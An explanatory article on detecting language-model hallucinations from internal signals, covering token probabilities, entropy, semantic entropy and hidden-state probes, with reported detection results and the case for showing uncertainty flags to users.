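# Showing users when a language model is unsure: hallucination flags from internal signals in real products

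## What an internal uncertainty signal is and why a product might show it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. These are hard to spot even by reading closely, since an invented reference looks just like a real one. But a model computes many numbers before it produces each word, and some of them may help show whether the word is wrong. An internal uncertainty signal is a score that software calculates from those numbers. When the score passes a threshold, a product could underline the sentence or put a warning beside it, so the user knows what to check.

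Most chat products only carry a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) starts from the complaint that users often accept wrong answers despite such notices. The notice is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, and it doesn't show which parts are unreliable when an answer mixes the two, such as a medical reply with sound general facts and an unreliable detail about listeria.

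### From hidden states to a written word

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked ChatGPT for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. It answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and said the work was from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. Kalai did study at Carnegie Mellon, but his dissertation has a different title and dates from 2001.

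A model produces such a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In the process described in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the software replaces each token of the text so far with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The vectors pass through the layers of a neural network, which calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a special token that ends the reply.

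The vectors inside the network are called hidden states. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding two corrections to the hidden state at each position in the text, one that draws on earlier tokens and one computed from the state itself. A model with 80 layers therefore produces 80 successive hidden states for every token, and a program with access to the running model can read any of them.

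After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix and gets one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, negative ones included. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line, which in simplified notation is

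p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the last hidden state, LN a rescaling step and W the matrix.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The softmax turns logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then usually picks a word at random in roughly those proportions, so "the" comes out about one time in three although "all" is more likely. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, even though the network produced the same logits. Anyone who reads probabilities as a sign of doubt therefore needs to know which temperature produced them.

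For the dissertation answer, the probabilities might have looked like this (the figures are made up for illustration):

| Token in the answer | Probability | What competed with it |
|---|---|---|
| "20" | 0.98 | "19" |
| "02" | 0.31 | "01", "03", "00" |
| "CMU" | 0.90 | "MIT" |
| "entitled" | 0.40 | "titled", "called" |
| "Boosting", opening the title | 0.06 | hundreds of other opening words |
| "Learning", closing the title | 0.98 | almost nothing |

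A raw token probability mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. The probabilities are low at "02" and "Boosting", where the model made up details. "Learning" is part of the same false title, but it scores high because hardly any other word can follow "Other Topics in Machine". The word "entitled" scores low because English has several ways to introduce a title.

The simplest internal-state signal is the probability in the middle column, or its logarithm, the log-probability (logprob). Entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the whole vocabulary at one step, takes in the competitors as well. A probe reads further inside. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, take a token's hidden state h from a layer near the top of the network and compute

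p = σ(w · h + b)

They multiply each number in h by a weight, add up the results and a constant b, and use σ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. They fit the weights on answers in which a labelling system has marked the invented names, dates and citations. The output estimates the probability that the token is part of an invented name, date or citation.

Users need marks on words or phrases, so designers must also decide how to combine the scores of individual tokens. Villavicencio and colleagues average the logprobs of a word's tokens, convert the average into an uncertainty of 1 − exp(average), and shade the word a darker red as the uncertainty rises. With the made-up figures in the table, "2002" would get 0.45, because the average includes the safe "20" as well as the doubtful "02". Obeso and colleagues give a name or date the highest score of any token in it, because in a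 phrase like "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Their rule would give "2002" a score of 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, only a product using this second rule would flag the year.

These numbers should carry some information about errors because of how models are trained. In the first stage of training, the penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. When the training text doesn't determine the next token, the model therefore gets a lower penalty on average by spreading probability over the plausible candidates than by putting nearly all of it on one. Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues class them as arbitrary facts, with no pattern from which a model could derive the right one, and dissertation titles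 are similar.

Later stages of training reward other things, such as answers that people prefer. Most of the tests developers use to compare models also give no credit for "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that this favours models that guess. The resulting text can sound equally assured whether the underlying probabilities were 0.98 or 0.06, which is much of the appeal of checking internal signals.

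### Unsure, wrong, unsourced, hedged

Talk about "AI uncertainty" tends to conflate several things, including whether a model is unsure and whether its statement is wrong. Calling a model unsure means that its calculations spread probability over answers that differ in meaning. Whether its statement is wrong depends on the world. For example, Adam Kalai finished his PhD in 2001, regardless of how much probability a model gives to that year.

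Whether a statement has a source is a separate question, which depends on documents. To make their training data, Obeso and colleagues had a language model search the web and label each name, date or citation as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. They then treated everything without the "supported" label as hallucinated. This rule is practical, but it counts a true detail as hallucinated if no web page records it. A false story can also have many sources. Kalai and colleagues note that one common definition of hallucination depends only on whether a statement is grounded in the training data or the prompt, not on whether it is true.

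Finally, a model may write that it is unsure, which is called verbalised confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the answer to "how confident are you?" is more generated text, and that it reflects how people express confidence. The stated confidence can be higher or lower than the model's probabilities suggest. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates and never said "I don't know". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes the reverse. A model asked how to bring on a sneeze that will not come picked the correct option (look towards sunlight) and gave the same answer on repeated tries, yet hedged with phrases such as "not completely confident". For this reason, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) scores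 stated confidence and token probability separately on the same questions.

### The confident error

Set the model's state against the truth of the statement and there are four cases:

| | Statement right | Statement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model sure | Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* | Einstein failed mathematics at school (a misconception the model has learned) |
| Model unsure | The drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C | Kalai's dissertation has the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms…" |

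*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) gives the example of a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which is wrong. The model is equally uncertain each time, and random sampling determines which answer it gives. The paper uses "confabulation" only for claims that are wrong and arbitrary in this way, not for errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

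Someone has to choose how certain a model must be before it counts as sure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measures certainty in several ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. It sets the threshold to minimize the total number of wrong answers counted as sure and right answers counted as unsure, treating both errors as equally bad. A product could weigh them differently.

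A flag based on uncertainty marks the answers in the bottom row of the table. It catches the invented title, raises a false alarm over sotorasib when the answer happens to be right, and misses the Einstein error. The Einstein error is the hardest to deal with. If the training text repeats the story of his bad marks far more often than it corrects it, giving the false answer a high probability lowers the training penalty, and the signal accurately reflects the agreement in that text. (The strongest current models have presumably read the correction too, so live examples are likely to be more obscure.) Asking again helps little, because if a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.97, ten fresh draws will all repeat it about 74% of the time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) calls such answers "stable false attractors".

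A model can also make a confident error on a question it is able to answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues pick questions that a model consistently gets right, put them inside a message in the voice of a schoolchild with a big project, and look for wrong answers given with high probability. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) bases a classification on whether the model has the correct information. "Certainty misalignment" means that the model has the information but contradicts it with high certainty, and an "uninformed guess" means that it lacks the information and is just as certain. Certainty misalignment may be easier to detect, because the hidden states might show a conflict that is not visible in the output probabilities, whereas a model that has only ever absorbed the misconception may have no such conflict.

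Confident errors matter more once a product shows flags, because unflagged sentences start to look as if they have been checked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a confidence display could point users to the claims that need verification but could also give them false reassurance.

### Scoring a detector on 100 statements

Suppose a model writes 100 statements, 20 wrong and 80 correct. A detector flags 22 of them, 14 wrong and 8 correct.

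Recall is the share of wrong statements that the detector flags, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of correct statements that it flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are wrong, here 14 out of 22. Unlike the other two, it depends on how many of the statements were wrong. Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false positive rate. The detector might then flag 18 of the 20 wrong statements (90%) and 24 of the 80 correct ones (30%).

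Since each threshold gives a different pair of numbers, researchers often report a single figure for all thresholds, the AUC. It is the share of pairs, each made of one wrong and one correct statement, in which the wrong statement has the higher score. With 20 wrong and 80 correct statements, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, and if the wrong statement scores higher in 1,376 of them, the AUC is 0.86. Random scores would give about 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank statements, so a builder can't use it to work out how many flags users will see, which depends on the threshold, or whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of error, which is called calibration.

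### The argument for showing the signal

The case for showing users flags holds only if five premises are all true. A good AUC on a test set supports only the first.

1. The model's internals carry information about its errors. This could fail because a misconception that the model has learned may look, from the inside, just like a fact.
2. The score keeps its meaning on the product's own traffic. This could fail because the builder fits the score on, say, trivia questions, and the users then arrive with contracts and tax forms.
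3. Flags are right often enough to deserve attention. This could fail because, when few statements are wrong, even a low false positive rate can leave most flags sitting on correct ones.
4. The builder can compute the score in time. This could fail because the provider of a closed model, one that customers reach only through its service, keeps the hidden states to itself, or because the score arrives after the user has already copied the answer.
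5. Users who see the flags decide better, whatever they say about how far they trust the product. This could fail because people may ignore the flags, throw out correct answers that carry one, or stop checking the sentences that don't.

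## Signals read from output probabilities

The first premise requires a score that tends to be higher for wrong statements than for correct ones. The easiest such scores to obtain come from the probabilities a model already computes to generate text. They need no labelled examples, and most take only a few lines of arithmetic.

### From token probabilities to a score

Let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens of its answer, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is their product. Long products shrink towards zero, so researchers add the log-probabilities instead:

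log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N

In the made-up dissertation example, "20" had a probability of 0.98 and "02" had 0.31. Their log probabilities add up to −0.02 − 1.17 = −1.19, so "2002" had a probability of 0.30.

This sum penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.59 and an answer of 40 tokens gets 0.015, although the model was no less sure at any step. Length normalisation divides the sum by N. Perplexity is the same average with the logarithm undone and the sign reversed:

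perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 1 means that every token had a probability of 1. The answer "2002" has a perplexity of 1.81, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 1.81 equally likely tokens at each step. The two answers whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 both have a perplexity of 1.11.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* notes that length normalisation has had some empirical success but has little theory behind it. Averaging can also hide a single unlikely token. If a sentence has 39 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one invented digit with 0.05, its perplexity is 1.09, so it looks safer than a harmless sentence with 0.9 throughout, whose perplexity is 1.11. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead scores an answer by its least likely token, because one doubtful digit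 is enough to spoil a number.

For entropy, let q(v) be the probability of token v at one step. Then

H = −Σ q(v) · log q(v)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the toy example of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for", it is 1.21 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. The logprob changes depending on whether the software draws "all" or "the", but the entropy stays the same.

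Villavicencio and colleagues give each word a score of 1 − exp(average logprob), which equals 1 − 1/perplexity. They leave out punctuation and formatting marks. Readers can hover over a word to see its score and adjust the threshold above which words are highlighted.

The paper's example is "uncertainty", split into "un", "certain" and "ty". If these tokens have probabilities of 0.20, 0.95 and 0.999, the displayed uncertainty is 0.43. If the whole word were a single token with the same total probability, the display would show 0.81. Averaging therefore tends to understate the uncertainty of rare surnames, which tokenizers usually break into several pieces and which are the sort of thing models invent.

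### Doubt about wording, doubt about fact

The main objection to all these scores is that they also pick up doubt about wording, as with "entitled" in the dissertation example.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model would answer "Paris" with a probability of 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.35 and "France's capital is Paris" with 0.25. The entropy over these replies is 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347, or about 1.08 nats. If someone asks when an obscure scholar finished a dissertation, and the model would answer 2001, 2002 or 2003 with the same three probabilities, the entropy is also 1.08 nats. The model is unsure of the fact only in the second case, but no threshold on this entropy can flag the date without also flagging the capital.

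The same split can happen within a single token, and it can even cause the error. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give the case of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. At the first token, the model gave 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", and about 0.50 to correct openings altogether. But the largest single probability, 0.312, went to "Mos", which begins a different answer. Software that always takes the likeliest token picks "Mos". Across nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers came with a probability of at least 0.2 on openings of the right one. (A product can't compute that total, since doing so requires knowing the right answer.)

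In running text, a model is unsure about wording almost everywhere. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) split 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, 15% of which were hallucinated. Token probability and entropy, computed with Llama 3 8B, both reached an AUC of only 0.57. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, entropy flagged 86% of the hallucinated units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were hallucinated, compared with 15% for flagging at random.

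Many of the false alarms fell on names and on the first words of sentences. A sentence can open in many ways, so its first words get low probabilities whether or not the sentence is true. Hallucinations were more common near the ends of sentences: 36% of the last six words were hallucinated, compared with 9% of the first six.

These figures may understate the method, because the probabilities came from Llama rereading text that ChatGPT had written. Probabilities from the model that wrote the text might have worked better. Obeso and colleagues used those, and perplexity and entropy reached AUCs of 0.71 to 0.76 on long answers to general factual prompts and about 0.65 on long medical answers. These results are better than 0.57 but still a weak basis for underlining text.

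Yeh and colleagues also tried to improve the scores. One method addresses the wording problem directly by grouping the ten most likely alternatives at each token according to whether they agree with the chosen one, but its AUC was still only 0.57. Another method, Focus, did much better, with an AUC of 0.78. It scores only keywords, corrects for how common each word is, and carries uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones using the model's attention weights, which aren't part of the output probabilities. Even at its best threshold, 62% of its flags were on correct text.

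### Semantic entropy

Another way to remove the wording is to compare whole answers. Semantic entropy does this in three steps, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, sets out as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The paper used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
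3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and take the entropy over the groups.

The answers about the capital of France form one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero. The answers about the dissertation form three groups, and the entropy stays at 1.08 nats.

A simpler variant counts answers instead of using their probabilities. If seven of ten answers name KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib and three name G12D, the entropy is 0.61 nats. In the paper, this variant worked about as well. It uses only the text that the model writes, so strictly speaking it isn't an internal-state signal.

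*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a case in which token entropy indicated certainty and sampling indicated uncertainty. Qwen 0.5B wrongly answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper interprets this as the model being confident about each token but not about the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because five draws from a distribution with more than 0.999 probability on "D" would nearly always all be D. The samples presumably came from a different temperature or prompt, and a fair comparison would hold both fixed.

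In the *Nature* paper, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, a clear improvement on the 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long superseded, and they answered in full sentences, which can be paraphrased in many ways.

Semantic entropy can lose its advantage over plain token entropy when answers leave less room for paraphrase. Obeso and colleagues tested both on short trivia questions, scoring only the tokens of the answer. Token entropy reached 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Llama 3.3 70B, while semantic entropy reached 0.91 and 0.81. These figures probably overstate how well both methods work, because the test dropped any question that a model got right on some of its five tries and wrong on others.

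Grouping answers by meaning can also cause false alarms, because whether two answers mean the same thing depends on how much detail the person asking wanted. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were correct, but the method put them in separate groups because a year doesn't imply a day, and it raised a false alarm.

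Generating ten extra answers makes generation about eleven times as much work. Comparing them takes up to 90 judgements by the second model if no two answers agree, and 18 if they all do. A builder might accept this much work for one short answer to an important question.

Long answers are a bigger problem. If the software regenerates a sentence from a biography, one version may describe the subject's family and the next their profession. These differ in meaning, but the model may be sure of both facts and undecided only about which to mention first. The *Nature* paper's workaround was to break each biography into separate claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question. The paper tested this on 150 claims about 21 people, or about seven claims per biography. Even one question per claim requires about 21 extra answers per biography,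 plus the calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each name or date, sampled ten short continuations from that point and grouped them. The AUC was about 0.71 on general prompts and 0.60 to 0.65 on medical ones, no better than token entropy from a single pass. This is probably because a sentence cut off in the middle has many true continuations.

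### Models that reason before they answer

Leading models now commonly write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, and this changes what the probability of the answer measures. Call the question x, the reasoning r and the answer a. The probability at the answer's tokens is P(a | x, r), which is how predictable the answer is given the reasoning already on the page. The model's overall probability for that answer averages over all the reasoning it might have written:

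P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

A score based only on the final answer's probability misses the model's uncertainty about which reasoning chain to write. Suppose 60% of the possible chains for a measuring problem conclude "3 inches" and 40% conclude "2 inches", and the model then copies the conclusion into its answer with a probability of 0.99. The score will be 0.99 in either case, although the model's overall probability for "3 inches" is only about 0.6.

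Reasoning models often settle on an answer early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five of them and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first point at which a trial answer matched the final one.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how step-by-step reasoning affects hallucination detection. They gave multiple-choice science questions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 67% to 88%, and the entropy over the answer options fell from 67.7 to 4.9 on the paper's scale. But the AUC for detecting wrong answers from token probabilities fell from 0.78 to 0.70, because wrong answers now had high probabilities too. Detection got worse in 440 of the 768 combinations of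 model, dataset, prompt and detector.

Reasoning can lower AUC without damaging the signal, because it corrects the easy mistakes and the errors that remain may be harder to detect. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, avoid this problem in an experiment on models that answer questions about images. They measured how well each score ranks errors with a ratio that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On one set of questions, answer probability scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. They then kept the same reasoning and answers, but masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. The ratio rose to 0.475, whereas masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers were identical, so a change in accuracy can't explain the recovery. Much of the apparent confidence came from the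 answer already appearing in the reasoning.

The effect was larger in a model trained to reason. On visual mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right 80% of the time, against 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart, but the ratio for token entropy fell from 0.413 to −0.056. A product that flagged this model's answers by token entropy would have done slightly worse than flagging them at random. The fall was small on a harder set of university-level questions, from 0.479 to 0.403.

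Welch and colleagues found that comparing repeated answers worked much better. They ran each question ten times and measured the share of runs that agreed with the majority. On the mathematics problems, reasoning raised the ratio for this measure from 0.345 to 0.767. When they instead averaged the log-probabilities of the ten answers, reasoning lowered the ratio from 0.440 to 0.036, because each run ends nearly certain of its own conclusion. Counting agreement also failed to help on a test of recognising pet breeds, where the ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.223 with reasoning. A builder who relies on agreement must now generate ten chains of reasoning, each possibly thousands of tokens long, rather than ten short answers.

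### Hard questions and wrong answers

Even when output probabilities are informative, they are better at indicating which questions a model will answer correctly than which answer to a given question is correct. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared sequence log-probability with correctness in Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. Across questions in the same benchmark, accuracy usually rose with the probability of the answer, especially in post-trained models, but the relationship was inconsistent among repeated answers to the same question.

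*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares attempts at the same question and also compares different questions, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A score based on gaps between logits separated right from wrong attempts at the same question with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.64. Entropy was barely above chance on the mathematics, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.53. Between questions, the logit score put 68% to 78% of pairs in the right order.

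This limitation rules out using the score to pick the best of several drafts, but it matters less for a warning. A user with one answer on the screen mainly wants to know whether to check it, and a good reason to check is that the model often gets similar questions wrong.

It also does not address confident errors, which become more confident in larger instruction-tuned models. Yeom and colleagues studied cases where a model gave substantial probability to the right answer but began with a wrong token. The wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in models without instruction tuning.

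Output probabilities support the first premise for short factual answers that a model gives without reasoning first. The support is weak in long text, and after a chain of reasoning the probabilities of the answer's own tokens may give almost none, unless the builder runs the model several times. All these measurements come from open-weight models well behind those in today's leading products. The scores that need the least compute are unlikely to work better in those products, because the trend is towards longer reasoning.

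## Signals read from hidden states

A model calculates its output probabilities from its last hidden state, so the hidden states carry at least as much information about errors as the probabilities do. They may carry much more, because the final step keeps only what bears on the next token. But a hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them correlate with errors. A probe is a small classifier that learns this from labelled examples. It is harder to build than a logprob score, and mistakes in the labels can make its predictions wrong.

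### Training a probe

The recipe for a linear probe, the simplest kind, has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model and a position in the text, such as the last token of the answer.
2. Run the model over many statements and save the hidden state h at that layer and position.
3. Label each statement y = 1 if it is wrong and y = 0 if it is correct.
4. Find weights w and a constant b for which p = σ(w · h + b) is high on the wrong statements and low on the correct ones.
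5. Keep w and b fixed, and compute p for each new statement.

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers instead of 4,096, the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and b is −1. A statement with the hidden state (1.2, −0.4, 0.6) gets a total of 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 2.1, which σ converts to a score of 0.89. The penalty during fitting is −log p for a wrong statement and −log(1 − p) for a correct one, so here it is 0.12 if the statement is wrong and 2.2 if it is correct. The fitting software lowers the total penalty by repeatedly adding a small multiple of (y − p) · h to the weights. This moves the weights towards the hidden states of wrong statements that scored too low and away from those of correct statements that scored too high.

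A probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand training examples can fit chance patterns in the training statements. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports AUCs 0.09 to 0.20 higher on training data than on test data when nothing limited the probe. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting cut the gap to about 0.01.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the choice of layer matters little. The best results came from layers 14 to 18 in three models with about 30 layers each, but always using the middle layer lowered AUC by only about 0.01. They also tried twelve more elaborate designs, none of which clearly beat a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*,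 got their best results from small transformers that read all layers at once, but their five designs did not include a plain linear probe for comparison.

### Scoring names and dates in long answers

A single score is of little use for an answer several paragraphs long, and output probabilities also did badly on long text. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained probes that score every token. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity has clear boundaries, and software can score it as soon as it appears, whereas a claim is often complete only at the end of its sentence.

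The training prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and from about ten times as many new ones on specialised topics, biographies, research that needs citations and landmark American court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible. This gives a probe plenty of errors to learn from, but it also makes the text denser in checkable facts than most real chats.

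Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in the answers and looked them up with web search. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers from five open-weight models. The dataset also includes 3,000 short answers to trivia questions, which are much easier to label.

A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. For a larger check, a language model rewrote Wikipedia passages as chat replies and planted known errors in them. The labelling system caught 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%), but it also marked 15.8% of the untouched entities as hallucinated. It correctly labelled every planted error it picked out, and missed the rest because it never picked them out for labelling. Accuracy tests that score only the entities it picked out also omit these missed errors.

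The false marks are a bigger problem. If 20 of 100 entities are wrong, and the labelling system marks all 20 along with 15.8% of the 80 correct ones, about 13 of its 33 hallucination labels are mistaken. A detector that was right about every entity would get an AUC of only about 0.81 against those labels. Yet the probes scored up to 0.93 on long answers labelled by this system. Perhaps more than a fifth of the entities in those answers were wrong, or perhaps false marks were rarer there. But the probes may also have learned to predict which true details a web search fails to confirm, which would mostly be obscure ones.

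### A loss for the doubtful token

Suppose the labelling system marks "born in 2002" as wrong, and the probe gives its four tokens scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. The high score is on "02", where it belongs. The ordinary penalty, summed over the tokens, is 3.0 + 3.0 + 2.3 + 0.1 = 8.4, nearly all of it for low scores on harmless words. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ over tokens of wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ over entities of BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in the entity)

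BCE is the penalty described above, and wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. In the example, the second term is only 0.1, because one high score in the entity is enough. For a correct entity, the same term keeps every token's score low, because it penalizes the highest one. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

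The team trained a linear probe that leaves the language model unchanged, and a second version that adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices in the layers below the probe. The adapters change the hidden states so that errors become easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. With unrestricted adapters, Llama 3.1 8B won only 36% of quality comparisons against its original version, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 71% to 63%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original output probabilities raised the win rate to 53% and restored the MMLU score to 71%, while the AUC stayed at 0.89.

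These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the recall of the LoRA probe at a 10% false positive rate in the last column:

| Test | Better of perplexity and entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | LoRA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
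| MATH, worked solutions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probe detects hallucinations in long answers much better than entropy measures do. At the same false positive rate, token entropy caught 30% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact, and semantic entropy caught 39%. Results were similar for the smaller Llama, whose LoRA probe had a recall of 68%.

Accuracy didn't drop on HealthBench prompts, which weren't used in training, but the training prompts did include medical topics. The mathematics result is more surprising because the probes had learned to mark invented names and dates, yet they picked out solutions with a wrong final answer. Solution length may explain part of this result. Each solution got the highest score of any of its tokens, so long solutions had more chances of a high score, and hard problems tend to need long solutions. Scoring solutions by perplexity in the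 same way gave only 0.78, so length can't explain all of it.

Training probes only on trivia questions avoids the expensive labels, but on long answers these probes had AUCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Adding more trivia didn't close the gap. When probes were trained on long answers and tested on trivia, the drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

Asking a model whether it hallucinated is no substitute for reading its hidden states. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from models' answers back to them and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task hardly helped.

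Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production because, at a 10% false positive rate, the probes miss almost a third of the hallucinated entities in long answers.

### Other targets and other inputs

In a paper at EMNLP 2025, Han and colleagues trained linear probes to score whole claims from a single generated answer, in models of up to 405 billion parameters. Flagging claims is closer to what users want than flagging names, but the flag appears later.

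Semantic entropy probes can be trained without fact-checking any answers. The developer samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and fits a probe to predict it from one hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs no sampling. Obeso and colleagues describe the probes as competitive with semantic entropy computed from samples, but less accurate. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved documents, Rathmayr and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.809 for these probes and 0.803 for SAPLMA, an early probe trained on truth labels. In that comparison, at least, labels made without fact-checking worked as well as truth labels. However, an error that a model repeats every time has low semantic entropy, so the training labels mark it as safe.

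In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) add a few extra vectors to the model's input, usually before the first token. They train these vectors together with the probe's weights while the model stays frozen. The vectors don't correspond to words, but they work like an instruction learned by gradient descent. The hope is that the model will then process the text in a way that makes errors easier to detect from its hidden states. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, there are 24,577 values to train, compared with 4,097 for the probe alone.

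The method helped in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. For Qwen3 32B, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.87 on trivia, from 0.70 to 0.78 on school mathematics and from 0.74 to 0.84 on medical exam questions. For Qwen3 0.6B, both methods did little better than guessing on the medical questions. Because the extra vectors alter the hidden states, a product would presumably need to run the finished answer through the model a second time.

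The plain linear probes in this comparison did much worse on trivia than those of Obeso and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.76 for Qwen3 32B against 0.95 for Llama 3.3 70B. Part of the difference must come from borderline questions, which Obeso and colleagues left out and Mrykhin and Malykh kept. Users of a real product would ask them too. As model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the linear probe's AUC stayed flat on trivia and fell from 0.82 to 0.70 on school mathematics, perhaps because a better model gives fewer wrong answers to train the probe on.

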